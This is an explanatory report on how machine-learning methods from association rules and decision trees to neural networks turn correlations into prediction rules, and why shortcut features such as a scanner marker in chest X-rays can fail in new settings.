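# How machine learning turns correlations into rules, and how to tell whether a rule will hold on new data

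## What a learned rule is and what can be asked of it

In machine learning, a program uses recorded cases to work out how to make predictions, whereas older software follows instructions that somebody wrote. The program finds what went together with an outcome in past cases and uses it to guess the outcome in a new case. Spam filters, credit scores and programs that read X-rays work this way.

The idea is much older than the computer. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths from Breslau to make a table of how many people of each age lived there. It lists 445 people aged forty and 436 aged forty-one, so if the population holds steady, a forty-year-old has about a 2 per cent chance of dying within the year. Halley used such odds to price life annuities, which the English crown was then selling too cheaply to the young and too expensively to the old. He had no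 theory of why people die when they do. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, conclude from this example that prediction requires no physics.

### Written rules and fitted rules

Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a patient with a cough has pneumonia. A *feature* is a recorded property that a model may use as input, such as the patient's age, their temperature, or which scanner took the chest X-ray. The *label* is the outcome to predict, here pneumonia or no pneumonia. The *training data* are past cases with both features and label filled in. Training means searching a family of candidate rules for the one with the lowest average error on those cases, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). The result is a *learned rule*, a mapping from features to a predicted label.

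A learned rule may not look like a rule. A textbook example by Hardt and Recht, using data they tidied for the purpose, gives an easily read rule for guessing the sex of an abalone (a sea snail) from the rings on its shell. The best guess is "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. The Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, took in an image through 400 light sensors, multiplied each reading by a weight, added up the products and assigned the image to one of two classes by the sign of the sum. Whenever it misclassified an image, it adjusted the weights. A list of 400 weights is hard to recognise as a rule, but it maps features to a label just as the abalone threshold does.

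The alternative is to write the rules by hand, as programmers did for the *expert systems* of early artificial intelligence research. These systems succeeded in industry but adapted poorly to new information. A footnote in *10 Misunderstandings About Machine Learning*, a guide from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), explains that in machine learning "the algorithm learns rules as it establishes correlations between inputs and outputs", whereas in the older systems people first learn how two phenomena relate and then code the relationship in. The quality of a rule therefore depends on its author's knowledge if it was written by hand, and on the dataset if it was learned. The footnote's description is right if "establishes" means "finds", since the correlations are already in the data.

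"Correlation" also has to include any statistical dependence between two variables, whatever its shape. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of café terraces in Montréal. On warmer days more people have their morning coffee outside, until every table is full and more warmth makes no difference. A straight line fits that pattern badly, but temperature still provides information about the number of people outside.

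The hospital cares about patients it has yet to see, and low error on the training data does not guarantee low error on them. Hardt and Recht write the point as an identity:

R[f] = R_S[f] + (R[f] − R_S[f])

Here R[f] is the average error of the rule f over the whole population, R_S[f] is its average error on the training sample S, and the bracket is the *generalisation gap*. Training lowers R_S[f]. To estimate R[f], developers measure the error on cases kept out of training, which is called a *held-out test*. The estimate assumes that training cases, held-out cases and future patients all come from the same *distribution*, meaning that each combination of features and label turns up with the same frequency in all three. A *setting* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a region or a year. Many papers call it an "environment" or "domain".

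### Three questions

People can mean at least three things when they ask whether a rule is good. Does the pattern exist in the population the data came from, or only in the sample? Will it hold in another setting? Would changing a feature the rule uses change the actual outcome?

Accidental correlations are easy to find. Bell and Wang show one in which air pollution appears to vary with the phase of the moon, until a fresh sample removes the pattern. A held-out test guards against such accidents but little else, because the held-out cases come from the same source as the rest. Developers often arrange this on purpose. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) recall that a well-known collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of the popular version shuffled it so that the training and test sets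 had similar mixes of writers. They remark that nature does not shuffle data as we do. Shuffling discards the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

Suppose staff at the invented hospital X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner and send the others to a fixed one. Portable scans will be correlated with pneumonia in both the training data and the held-out cases. The pattern is real, and a rule that uses it will score well. But it won't hold at a second hospital that uses portable scanners for everybody. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with cows, which people mostly photograph on grass. If 80 per cent of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90 per cent of those from another do, grass predicts "cow" in both, but the difference suggests that the link depends on who took the pictures. A learner that pools the pictures may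 still rely on grass.

A pattern can also hold from one setting to the next without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase governs both the tidal range (the difference between high and low water) and how bright the night gets, so the two correlate. The correlation isn't simple, because the range peaks at both new and full moon while the brightness peaks only at full moon. Still, somebody who predicted the tides from a light meter might do reasonably well, and could expect to do so next year too. But lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tide. The moon's phase is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both a feature and the label and so makes them correlate. Switching on the floodlights is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a value from outside instead of observing the value it takes.

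AEPD gives age as a more everyday example of a confounder. In data on height and IQ test scores that omit age, taller people do better because children are shorter and score lower (presumably on raw scores, since IQ proper already corrects for age). AEPD concludes that people must ensure that the system identifies "the relevant variables (the causes)" for a prediction, but prediction does not require this. Height does predict the raw score in a population of mixed ages, and AEPD itself accepts that a system can infer diseases from symptoms, which are effects of the disease. When a feature is an effect of the label it is used to predict, it is called an *anti-causal feature*. For example, fever may be a reliable sign of pneumonia in many hospitals, even though lowering the fever does not cure the pneumonia.

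Hardt and Recht make the difference between seeing and setting precise with a toy population. Half the people exercise, and none of them is overweight or gets heart disease. Among the rest, one in three is overweight and, independently, one in three gets heart disease. The overall risk of heart disease is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. An overweight person cannot be exercising, so their risk is 1/3, which makes weight a useful predictor. But if everybody were made overweight without changing their exercise habits (written do(W := 1)), the risk would still be 1/6, because weight does not affect who gets heart disease. Whether seeing and setting agree depends on how the data came about. In a second toy population, where being overweight prompts people to exercise, half the overweight do and nobody else does. There, the risk is 1/6 both among people observed to be overweight and when everyone is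 made overweight.

More data of the same kind generally won't show what causes a correlation. A long record of tidal ranges and night brightness that omits the moon could mean that light pulls water, that water lights the sky, or that both have a common cause. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states the general result that several causal structures fit the observed distribution, however elaborate the learning method, and that causal conclusions need causal assumptions. Those assumptions, and the experiment that would test them, come from outside the table of data.

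*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) groups prediction in a changed distribution with prediction under an intervention, and classes causal models as capable of both and statistical models as capable of neither. An intervention is one way of changing a distribution, and a purely statistical model has no guarantee of holding once conditions change. But it can still hold, as the light-meter rule does from one year to the next. A causal link, in turn, can weaken in new conditions: drought ruins a harvest, but does much less damage where farmers irrigate. For someone deciding whether to use a rule, it therefore seems better to ask two separate questions: whether it will predict well in changed conditions, and whether it will predict the effect of an intervention.

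### What "spurious" means, and to whom

The word "spurious" is common in this literature, but it is used in two senses, which obscures the distinctions just drawn. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect causation, because it is a coincidence or the result of a confounder. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) use this definition in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* and show mathematically that such correlations can improve performance as long as the test data come from the training distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The link between tide and night brightness is spurious in the first sense but not the second. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) also uses the second sense, contrasting spurious correlations, which are specific to an environment,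 with stable ones that persist across environments. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use both senses in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. Their abstract explains that features are "spurious" because their correlations tend to change when real-world data shift, but their main text opens with the definition from statistics.

Others define spuriousness by the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Steinmann, Divo and colleagues call a correlation with the label spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. They use photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where water in the background indicates the type of bird. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird is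 spurious in the same photographs. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, has the loosest definition, which counts as spurious any pair of label and attribute for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). That inequality means only that the attribute carries information about the label, so taken literally, the definition makes fever a spurious sign of pneumonia. Presumably it is meant for attributes that somebody has already judged irrelevant, in which case that judgement, rather than the formula, separates spurious attributes from relevant ones.

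Bell and Wang studied what that judgement is based on. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and an open-access PDF. From a random sample of 200, they kept 49 relevant papers and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Both authors coded these 65 papers independently and compared their readings until they had a shared codebook. With a research assistant, they then applied it to the other 513 papers and kept 222, for a total of 287. Only 12 of the 287 (4 per cent) relied on a causal definition. The other reasons fell into four "frames", and a paper could use more than one.

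| Frame | Correlations a model should use | Papers (of 287) | What has to be settled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Those that hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) | Which unseen data |
| Relevance | Those relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | What exactly the task is |
| Harmfulness | Those that are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) | Which harms count |
| Human-likeness | Those a human would use for the same task | 53 (18%) | How humans do it |

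The percentages are rough. The first round kept about a quarter of a random draw, and the second kept about 43 per cent of the remainder. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, so the screening was probably stricter the first time. But causal definitions are so rare that this difference does not overturn the finding.

The field can use such a loose word because, when all four objections apply to a rule, nobody needs to specify which one is meant. For example, a model trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Bell and Wang point out that one may object to this on any of the four grounds: the token has nothing to do with lungs, its position will differ elsewhere, no physician would diagnose from it, and a misdiagnosis could hurt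 someone.

However, a rule can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Minority groups are the target of much online abuse, so mentions of them correlate with toxic comments. Bell and Wang accept that this correlation is real and stable, but a filter that uses it penalises innocent mentions of those groups, so a rule can generalise and still do harm. Human-likeness conflicts with the aim of much medical AI, which is to do better than doctors and may well require cues that no doctor uses. Relevance can depend on an arbitrary list of permitted labels. In ImageNet, a standard image collection, a photograph of an angler holding up a tench counts as a picture of a tench, and the thousand classes include "scuba diver" but neither "angler" nor "person". Generalisability is meaningless as a requirement unless it specifies the distributions in which the rule should hold. No rule holds in every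 possible distribution, so if that were the requirement, every correlation would be spurious. Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely name the distributions they have in mind.

From here on, *spurious correlation* has its statistical meaning, a correlation that comes from chance, a confounder or selection rather than from one variable causing the other. Selection can create a correlation between two diseases that are unrelated in the general population. If either disease is enough to get a person admitted to hospital, inpatients who have one are less likely to have the other. The correlation between fever and pneumonia is not spurious, because pneumonia causes fever, although treating the fever would not cure the pneumonia.

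A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting where the model will be used. The portable scanner is a shortcut for any model meant for the second hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which popularized the term, applies it to a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. This report applies it to the feature, so calling a feature a shortcut doesn't imply that a given model relies on it. A *stable feature* is one whose relation to the label stays the same in the new setting, whether or not it causes the label. Night brightness is a stable predictor of the tide, even though the correlation is spurious. *Confounder* also keeps its causal meaning here, as Steinmann and colleagues recommend, although some machine-learning papers use it for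 what this report calls a shortcut.

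## Turning counts into rules

Suppose the invented hospital's portable scanner prints a small marker in the corner of every image, and radiologists note whether they see an *opacity* on each chest X-ray, a pale patch where a healthy lung looks dark. The hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 500 of whom had pneumonia. The marker appears on 450 scans of patients with pneumonia and 50 scans of patients without it. Those 50 patients were perhaps too ill with something else to walk to the fixed scanner. An opacity appears on 400 scans of patients with pneumonia and 100 scans of patients without it. All these figures are fictitious.

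We can fill in the rest of the table by assuming that marker and opacity are *independent given the disease*. Opacities then appear on 80 per cent of scans from patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of scans from patients without it, whether or not the scans are marked. So of the 450 marked scans from patients with pneumonia, 360 show an opacity and 90 do not.

| Invented hospital | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | All |
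|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and opacity | 360 | 10 | 370 |
| Marker only | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Opacity only | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Neither | 10 | 360 | 370 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Across the hospital, the marker and the opacity tend to occur together. An opacity appears on 74 per cent of marked scans and 26 per cent of unmarked ones, because both features are more common in pneumonia. The two therefore carry some of the same information, which affects how much one adds once the other is known.

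### Association rules

The most direct way to get rules from such a table came from retail. Bar codes let retailers record which items each customer bought together, and Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, wanted to search these records for regularities. A rule might be that 98 per cent of customers who buy tyres and car accessories also have their car serviced. They write an *association rule* as X ⇒ Y, where X and Y are sets of items that share no items. For the hospital, an item is a recorded fact such as "marker" or "pneumonia", and each patient corresponds to a shopping basket.

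The *support* of a rule is the share of all patients who have everything in X and Y. Its *confidence* is the share of patients with X who also have Y. For "marker ⇒ pneumonia", the support is 450/1,000 = 0.45 and the confidence is 450/500 = 0.9.

High confidence means little if Y is common. If 90 per cent of all patients had pneumonia, "born on a Tuesday ⇒ pneumonia" would have a confidence of about 0.9 too. *Lift* corrects for this by dividing the confidence by the share of all patients who have Y. A lift of 1 means X and Y are unrelated. The marker's lift is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so pneumonia is 1.8 times as common among patients with marked scans as among all patients.

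| Rule | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker ⇒ pneumonia | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Opacity ⇒ pneumonia | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Marker and opacity ⇒ pneumonia | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| Pneumonia ⇒ marker and opacity | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.95 |

The last two rows contain the same items in opposite directions. Their confidence differs, but their lift is identical, because lift is the support of X and Y together divided by the product of their separate supports, and swapping X and Y doesn't change that fraction. Azevedo and Jorge write in *Comparing Rule Measures for Predictive Association Rules* that lift "measures co-occurrence only (not implication)". Confidence depends on the rule's direction only because reversing the rule changes which group of patients goes in the denominator, so neither version shows what causes what.

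The arrow isn't a logical implication either. Agrawal and Srikant point out that X ⇒ Y and Y ⇒ Z may both hold while X ⇒ Z fails. Suppose the hospital accepts rules with a confidence of at least 0.8. "Marker ⇒ pneumonia" passes with 0.9 and "pneumonia ⇒ opacity" passes with 0.8, but "marker ⇒ opacity" fails with 0.74.

With two features, it is easy to list all the rules. But a shop with 1,000 products has about half a million pairs of products and 166 million triples, and counting them all would be very slow. Agrawal and Srikant's algorithm, Apriori, avoids most of that counting. The user sets a minimum support and a minimum confidence, and Apriori finds the item sets with enough support as follows.

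1. Count how many baskets contain each single item, and keep the items that reach the minimum support.
2. Build candidate sets one item larger by joining pairs of surviving sets that agree in everything except their last item. (Items stay in a fixed order, so that no set turns up twice.)
3. Delete any candidate that contains a smaller set which failed to reach the minimum.
4. Go through the baskets, count the remaining candidates and keep those with enough support. Return to step 2, and stop when nothing new survives.

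The deletion in step 3 is safe because every basket that contains A, B and C also contains A and B. The count for the triple cannot exceed the count for the pair, so if a pair is too rare, every larger set that contains it is too rare. In Agrawal and Srikant's example, the surviving triples are {1 2 3}, {1 2 4}, {1 3 4}, {1 3 5} and {2 3 4}. Joining them gives two candidates, {1 2 3 4} and {1 3 4 5}. The algorithm deletes {1 3 4 5} because {1 4 5} is not among the surviving triples, and counts only {1 2 3 4}. (A later passage in the paper mistakenly gives {1 3 4 5} as the set that remains.) Two older algorithms, AIS and SETM, built their candidates from each basket as they read it, and would have produced five candidates from a basket containing all five items.

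In a longer version of the paper, Agrawal and Srikant compare the run times of SETM and Apriori on 100,000 simulated baskets averaging ten products each. With a minimum support of 0.5 per cent, SETM took 1,878 seconds and Apriori took 15.

Support makes the search fast, but it is a poor guide to which rules are reliable. If the hospital sets the minimum at 400 patients, marker, opacity and pneumonia all meet it with 500 each. Among the pairs, marker with pneumonia (450) and opacity with pneumonia (400) meet it, but marker with opacity (370) does not. Apriori therefore never counts the three together, and the hospital misses "marker and opacity ⇒ pneumonia", which has a support of only 360 patients but the highest confidence of any rule for pneumonia in the table.

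Once the program has found the frequent sets, it splits each one into a left and a right side in every possible way and keeps the splits with enough confidence. The longer version gives a shortcut for this step too. Moving an item from left to right never raises the confidence, because the left side then covers at least as many patients while the whole set stays the same. For example, moving "opacity" to the right in "marker and opacity ⇒ pneumonia" lowers the confidence from 0.97 to 0.72. If a rule fails, the program can therefore skip every rule made by moving more items from its left side to its right.

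With so many candidate rules, some pass by chance. Hahsler and Hornik report, in an abstract listed in *Research on Association Rule Mining*, that lift is poor at filtering out this random noise.

Association rules describe a database, but they can also predict. The usual method keeps only rules with the label on the right, and gives each new case the label from the best rule that matches it. The measure used to choose the best rule makes a big difference. Azevedo and Jorge compared several measures using held-out tests on 17 benchmark data sets. Choosing by confidence gave fewer errors than choosing by lift on 15 of them. In data on heart disease, the error rate was 18.5 per cent with confidence and 31.5 per cent with lift. In data on votes in the American House of Representatives, the rates were 8.1 per cent and 46.7 per cent respectively.

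Much of this follows from how lift is calculated. If one patient in ten has a disease, a rule that predicts it and is right half the time has a lift of 5. A rule that predicts its absence can't have a lift above 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even if it is always right. A patient who matches both rules therefore gets the diagnosis. Where all labels are equally common, lift is confidence multiplied by a constant, and on a collection of image segments with seven equally common labels the two measures had the same error rate, 9.9 per cent. The hospital's labels are also equally common, because half its patients have pneumonia, but the choice between lift and confidence would matter for a rarer disease.

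### Decision trees

Unlike a list of association rules, a *decision tree* specifies which feature to look at first. It tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads down a branch to another test or a predicted label.

*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes ID3, a program that builds decision trees from examples. Quinlan developed it after the AI researcher Donald Michie challenged him to decide, from patterns on the board alone, whether one side had lost a certain kind of chess endgame. More broadly, he wanted a faster way to produce rules than interviewing experts, which typically yielded a few rules a day when a complex task could need thousands. Far too many trees fit the examples to list them all and take the simplest, so ID3 chooses the most informative feature for the first test, divides the cases by their value for that feature, and repeats the procedure within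 each group.

To measure information, Quinlan takes a group with p cases of one label and n of the other, and computes

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

This quantity, the *entropy*, is the average number of bits needed to state a case's label. It is 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when all cases have the same label. The *information gain* of a feature is the entropy before splitting on that feature minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by group size.

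Before any split, the hospital has 500 patients with pneumonia and 500 without, so the entropy is 1 bit. Splitting on the marker gives one group of 450 patients with pneumonia and 50 without, and another with the numbers reversed. Each group has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the gain is 0.531 bits. Splitting on the opacity gives groups of 400 to 100 and 100 to 400, each with an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the gain is 0.278 bits. ID3 therefore tests the marker first.

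Within each group it can still split on the opacity, but the gain is now only 0.105 bits. That is less than half of the gain from splitting on the opacity alone, because the marker has already supplied the rest of the information. The extra split also changes no prediction. Among marked scans, 360 of the 370 patients with an opacity have pneumonia, as do 90 of the 130 without one, so both branches predict pneumonia. Among unmarked scans, both branches predict no pneumonia.

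A tree can use a feature that matters only in some cases, which a single ranking of features would miss. Quinlan's small example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for an unnamed activity. The outlook (sunny, overcast or rain) has the highest gain, at 0.246 bits, followed by humidity at 0.151, wind at 0.048 and temperature at 0.029. Every overcast morning is suitable. Suitability depends only on humidity on sunny mornings and only on wind on rainy ones, even though wind's gain was low across all 14 mornings. These three features classify every morning correctly, so the finished tree doesn't test temperature.

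Because ID3 chooses one feature at a time, it may overlook better trees, as Quinlan acknowledges. If the hospital stored half its X-rays as negatives, an opacity would look pale on an ordinary image and dark on a negative. If opacities were also equally common in both formats and occurred on half the scans, neither a pale patch nor the format alone would give any information about whether there is an opacity, but together they would show whether there is one. Each feature's gain would be zero, so ID3 would place any irrelevant feature with a slight accidental correlation above them in the tree.

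### Adding up the evidence

A classifier that follows its single best rule ignores the other features. *Naive Bayes* combines the features using only the counts for each one. It works with *odds*, the probability that a patient has pneumonia divided by the probability that they do not. By Bayes' rule, seeing a feature multiplies these odds by the feature's frequency among patients with pneumonia divided by its frequency among the other patients.

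For a patient with both marker and opacity, this gives

(500/500) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.8/0.2) = 1 × 9 × 4 = 36

The table gives the same result, 360 patients to 10. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the features are independent given the disease. The method is called "naive" because it assumes this independence whether or not it is true.

Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount. The marker adds ln 9 = 2.197 when present and subtracts 2.197 when absent. The opacity adds or subtracts ln 4 = 1.386. The starting odds are even, so they contribute 0. A total above 0 means pneumonia is more likely than not.

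| Marker | Opacity | Total log-odds | Probability of pneumonia | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +3.58 | 0.97 | 360 of 370 |
| Yes | No | +0.81 | 0.69 | 90 of 130 |
| No | Yes | −0.81 | 0.31 | 90 of 130 |
| No | No | −3.58 | 0.03 | 360 of 370 |

The marker and the opacity point to different answers for 260 patients, and the marker determines the prediction every time because 2.197 is greater than 1.386. The predictions are therefore the same as if the opacity had never been recorded, and 900 of the 1,000 are correct. A rule based on the opacity alone would get 800 right. The calculation is correct, since following the marker gives the right answer for 180 of the 260 patients and following the opacity does so for only 80.

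The opacity still affects the probabilities, which matters if the hospital uses a threshold other than 50 per cent. If doctors follow up everyone whose risk is above 30 per cent, they will include the patients with an opacity and no marker. They will then catch 490 of the 500 cases of pneumonia instead of 450, but with 140 false alarms instead of 50. Accuracy alone would not show that the opacity was useful.

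The independence assumption causes large errors when the same information appears twice. Suppose the hospital's booking system also records who had a portable scan, in a column that always matches the marker. Naive Bayes counts the evidence again and adds another 2.197. A patient with a marked scan and no opacity then gets a probability of 95 per cent, although the true figure in the table is still 69 per cent.

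### Fitting weights to errors

*Logistic regression* uses the same kind of sum but fits all its weights together, which avoids the double counting. It is also the simplest example of ERM.

What counts as an error in ERM depends on the *loss function* ℓ, which assigns a cost to each prediction given the true label. Rossi (2021), in *Empirical Risk Minimization*, defines the loss so that a correct prediction costs nothing. In symbols, with F for the family of candidate rules and n for the number of training cases, the task is to

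minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all f in F

Here xᵢ stands for the features of case i and yᵢ for its label. Two yes-or-no features give four kinds of patient, and so 16 possible rules for assigning a label to each kind. If every mistake counts as 1, the best of the 16 rules predicts pneumonia exactly when the marker is present, and it makes 100 mistakes. The choice of a family of rules matters more with many features. Bousquet, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, warns that a family that is too small cannot fit the data, while a large one can produce an "artificially good agreement" with the data that only a held-out test reveals. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, therefore presents *structural risk minimisation* alongside ERM, which does not take the richness of the family into account as structural risk minimisation does.

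A family of rules with thousands of weights has too many candidates to list. Counting mistakes is also a poor guide for adjusting the weights, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged. Logistic regression uses a smoother loss. It computes a total z = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is the value of feature j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant, and converts it into the probability p of pneumonia, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is −ln p if the patient has pneumonia and −ln(1 − p) if not, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

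If every patient in a group gets the same probability, the lowest possible average of this loss, measured in bits, is the group's entropy. The decision-tree algorithm ID3 therefore chooses at each step the split that reduces the training loss most, though it looks only one step ahead.

If y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, the derivative of the loss with respect to z works out as p − y. Since z contains the term wⱼxⱼ, the derivative with respect to wⱼ is (p − y)xⱼ. To reduce the loss, training moves each weight in the opposite direction, by a small multiple of

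average of (y − p) × xⱼ

The first factor is a patient's remaining error, the label minus the predicted probability. A feature's weight grows if the model still tends to underestimate the risk of patients who have that feature. When the errors average zero, as they do once b is fitted, the average product of the error and the feature is their covariance, which equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Every patient contributes in proportion to their error, whereas in the Perceptron only misclassified patients contribute.

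In the hospital example, we code each feature as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and start all weights at zero, so every patient has a predicted probability of 0.5. The formula gives 0.4 for the marker and 0.3 for the opacity, so both weights grow, the marker's faster. After two full-size steps, the weights are about 0.67 and 0.48. Training continues until the average is zero for both features, which happens when the weights reach 2.197 and 1.386, the naive Bayes values. The two methods agree because the features are independent given the disease, as naive Bayes assumes.

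During training, the push on the opacity's weight depends on how much of the error the marker has already removed. Suppose training fits the marker first, up to its full weight of 2.197, while the opacity's weight stays at zero. The push on the opacity's weight is then 0.108, little more than a third of its starting value. Opacities are still as common in pneumonia as before, but the marker has already removed most of the errors that an opacity could have corrected.

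If the hospital adds the booking-system column that duplicates the marker, both columns get the same update at every training step. If their weights start at zero, each ends up at about 1.10, and the predicted probabilities stay correct. But someone who reads the fitted weights to see what the model relies on will see opacity ranked first, at 1.386, even though the two scanner columns together still outweigh it whenever they disagree with it.

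The formula treats every feature as a column of numbers, regardless of what the feature means. If one column represents a printed marker and another a diseased lung, the one that accounts for more of the remaining error gets the larger change in weight.

### Learning the features as well

All these methods need somebody to choose the columns first. In the hospital, radiologists looked at the scans and recorded whether each showed an opacity. A *neural network* can start from the image itself, as a long list of pixel brightnesses, and learn which combinations of pixels to use.

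It does this with at least one layer of *hidden units* between the input and the prediction. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes the result through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The model then uses the units' outputs to make its prediction, as logistic regression uses recorded features.

The X-rays stored as negatives show what this adds. Let u be 1 if the patch is pale and 0 if it is dark, and let v be 1 if the image is a negative and 0 if not. There is an opacity exactly when u and v differ. No weighted sum c + w₁u + w₂v can be positive in both cases where they differ and negative in both cases where they match. The totals for the two differing cases add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do the totals for the two matching cases, so the same number would have to be both positive and negative. Two hidden units solve this.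 One computes u − v, the other v − u, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Their sum is 1 when u and v differ and 0 when they match, so the network has constructed the feature "opacity" from two inputs that were useless separately.

The designer does not have to choose those sums, because training fits the weights inside the hidden units too. If unit k has weight wₖ in the final prediction, the push on the weight that connects it to input j is

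average of (y − p) × wₖ × sₖ × xⱼ

where sₖ is the slope of the unit's non-linear function at its current value. The remaining error, y − p, appears here just as it did in logistic regression. The two new factors measure how strongly a change inside the unit would affect the final total. Networks with more layers multiply in more such factors, and *backpropagation* is the procedure that calculates them efficiently, working from the output back to the input.

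A network trained on the hospital's images could develop a unit that responds to the marker even if nobody listed the marker as a feature. Pixels in that corner correlate with the remaining error, so their weights grow. The model that detected a metal token in chest X-rays had also learned from images. Language models train on the same principle, with the next piece of text as the label. How simple a usable feature is to compute also affects how much a network relies on it, and a printed marker in a fixed corner may well be simpler to detect than a diseased lung.

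This makes the learned rule harder to inspect. A doctor who suspects the marker can look up its weight in the logistic regression. The network has no single weight for the marker, and its response to the marker may be spread over many units that also respond to other things.

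## Predicting which pattern a neural network will learn

Suppose that for one year the hospital sends every patient with pneumonia to the portable scanner and everybody else to the fixed one, and that opacities appear on exactly the same scans as the marker. A network trained on that year's images can reach zero error by detecting the marker, the opacity, or a combination of the two. These rules give different answers only on scans that have one feature without the other, and there were none that year. The rules therefore have the same training error, so ERM does not favor any of them, and a held-out test from the same year cannot distinguish them either.

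Training still ends with one rule, which depends on the network's structure, its starting weights and the way training updates them. The range of possible rules is enormous, since large networks can fit even random labels. But if training is more likely to produce some kinds of rule than others, a developer may be able to predict, before a network fails at a second hospital, that it will use the marker.

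### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to produce simple rules. Researchers had proposed it to explain why networks do well on new data even though they can memorise their training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Their opening example is telling white swans from bears. Colour is enough to distinguish them unless the bear is a polar bear. Shape almost always works, but it requires a more complicated rule.

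To predict which kind of feature a network would learn, one study measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces the boundary between the two labels needs if a classifier uses that feature alone. In the study's artificial data, each feature is a number between −1 and 1. For a *linear* feature, one label has values above 0.1 and the other has values below −0.1, so a single cut separates them. For a *5-slab* feature, the labels occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Either kind of feature predicts the label perfectly. One data set combined a single linear feature with 49 5-slab features and was randomly rotated so that no feature had an input column to itself.

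After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled one kind of feature among the test cases, which cut its link with the label, and checked whether the predictions changed. When they shuffled the linear feature, the networks did no better than chance. When they shuffled all the 5-slab features at once, neither the predictions nor the networks' confidence changed. The result was the same for three types of network, and it also held when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. Without the linear feature, networks given the same number of examples used the 5-slab features and reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

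The same happened with images. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pictures perfectly using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs made no difference. Yet one of these networks, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

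The digit was the more accurate of the two features, but networks can also prefer a simple feature that is less accurate. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for 10 per cent of cases, which limited any rule based on it alone to 95 per cent accuracy. They combined it with 7-slab features that each predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored about 95 per cent, and shuffling showed that they used only the noisy linear feature. When trained without that feature, they reached 100 per cent. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even when the test data come from the training distribution, and a developer could not tell from the 95 per cent score alone that a better rule was available.

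These data sets were built to have one feature much simpler than the rest, but real images rarely divide so neatly. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same thing happens more widely, and hypothesise that real shortcuts tend to be simple. The hospital's marker may be one of these simple shortcuts, but this is hard to confirm because nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a diseased lung.

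### How one feature holds back another

In logistic regression, the push on each weight shrinks with the remaining error, which suggests why a network might never learn the complex feature. At the start, every patient has a predicted probability of 0.5, so the size of the error is 0.5. Once the network has learned the marker well enough to give the correct label a probability of 0.99, the error has shrunk to 0.01. In the year when marker and opacity always agreed, the push on the opacity's weight therefore becomes fifty times smaller.

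This effect is called *gradient starvation*, and Pezeshki and colleagues studied it in a 2021 paper of that name. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, looked for it in a classifier trained to recognise toxic online comments. They measured the size of the gradient each comment produced during training. For the majority of comments, which the shortcut classified correctly, the gradient soon almost vanished. For a minority that the shortcut misclassified (toxic comments about Black people), it began high but eventually decayed too. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting the majority with the shortcut and then memorising the exceptions. If so, a few counterexamples in the training data may not be enough for the network to learn a better rule.

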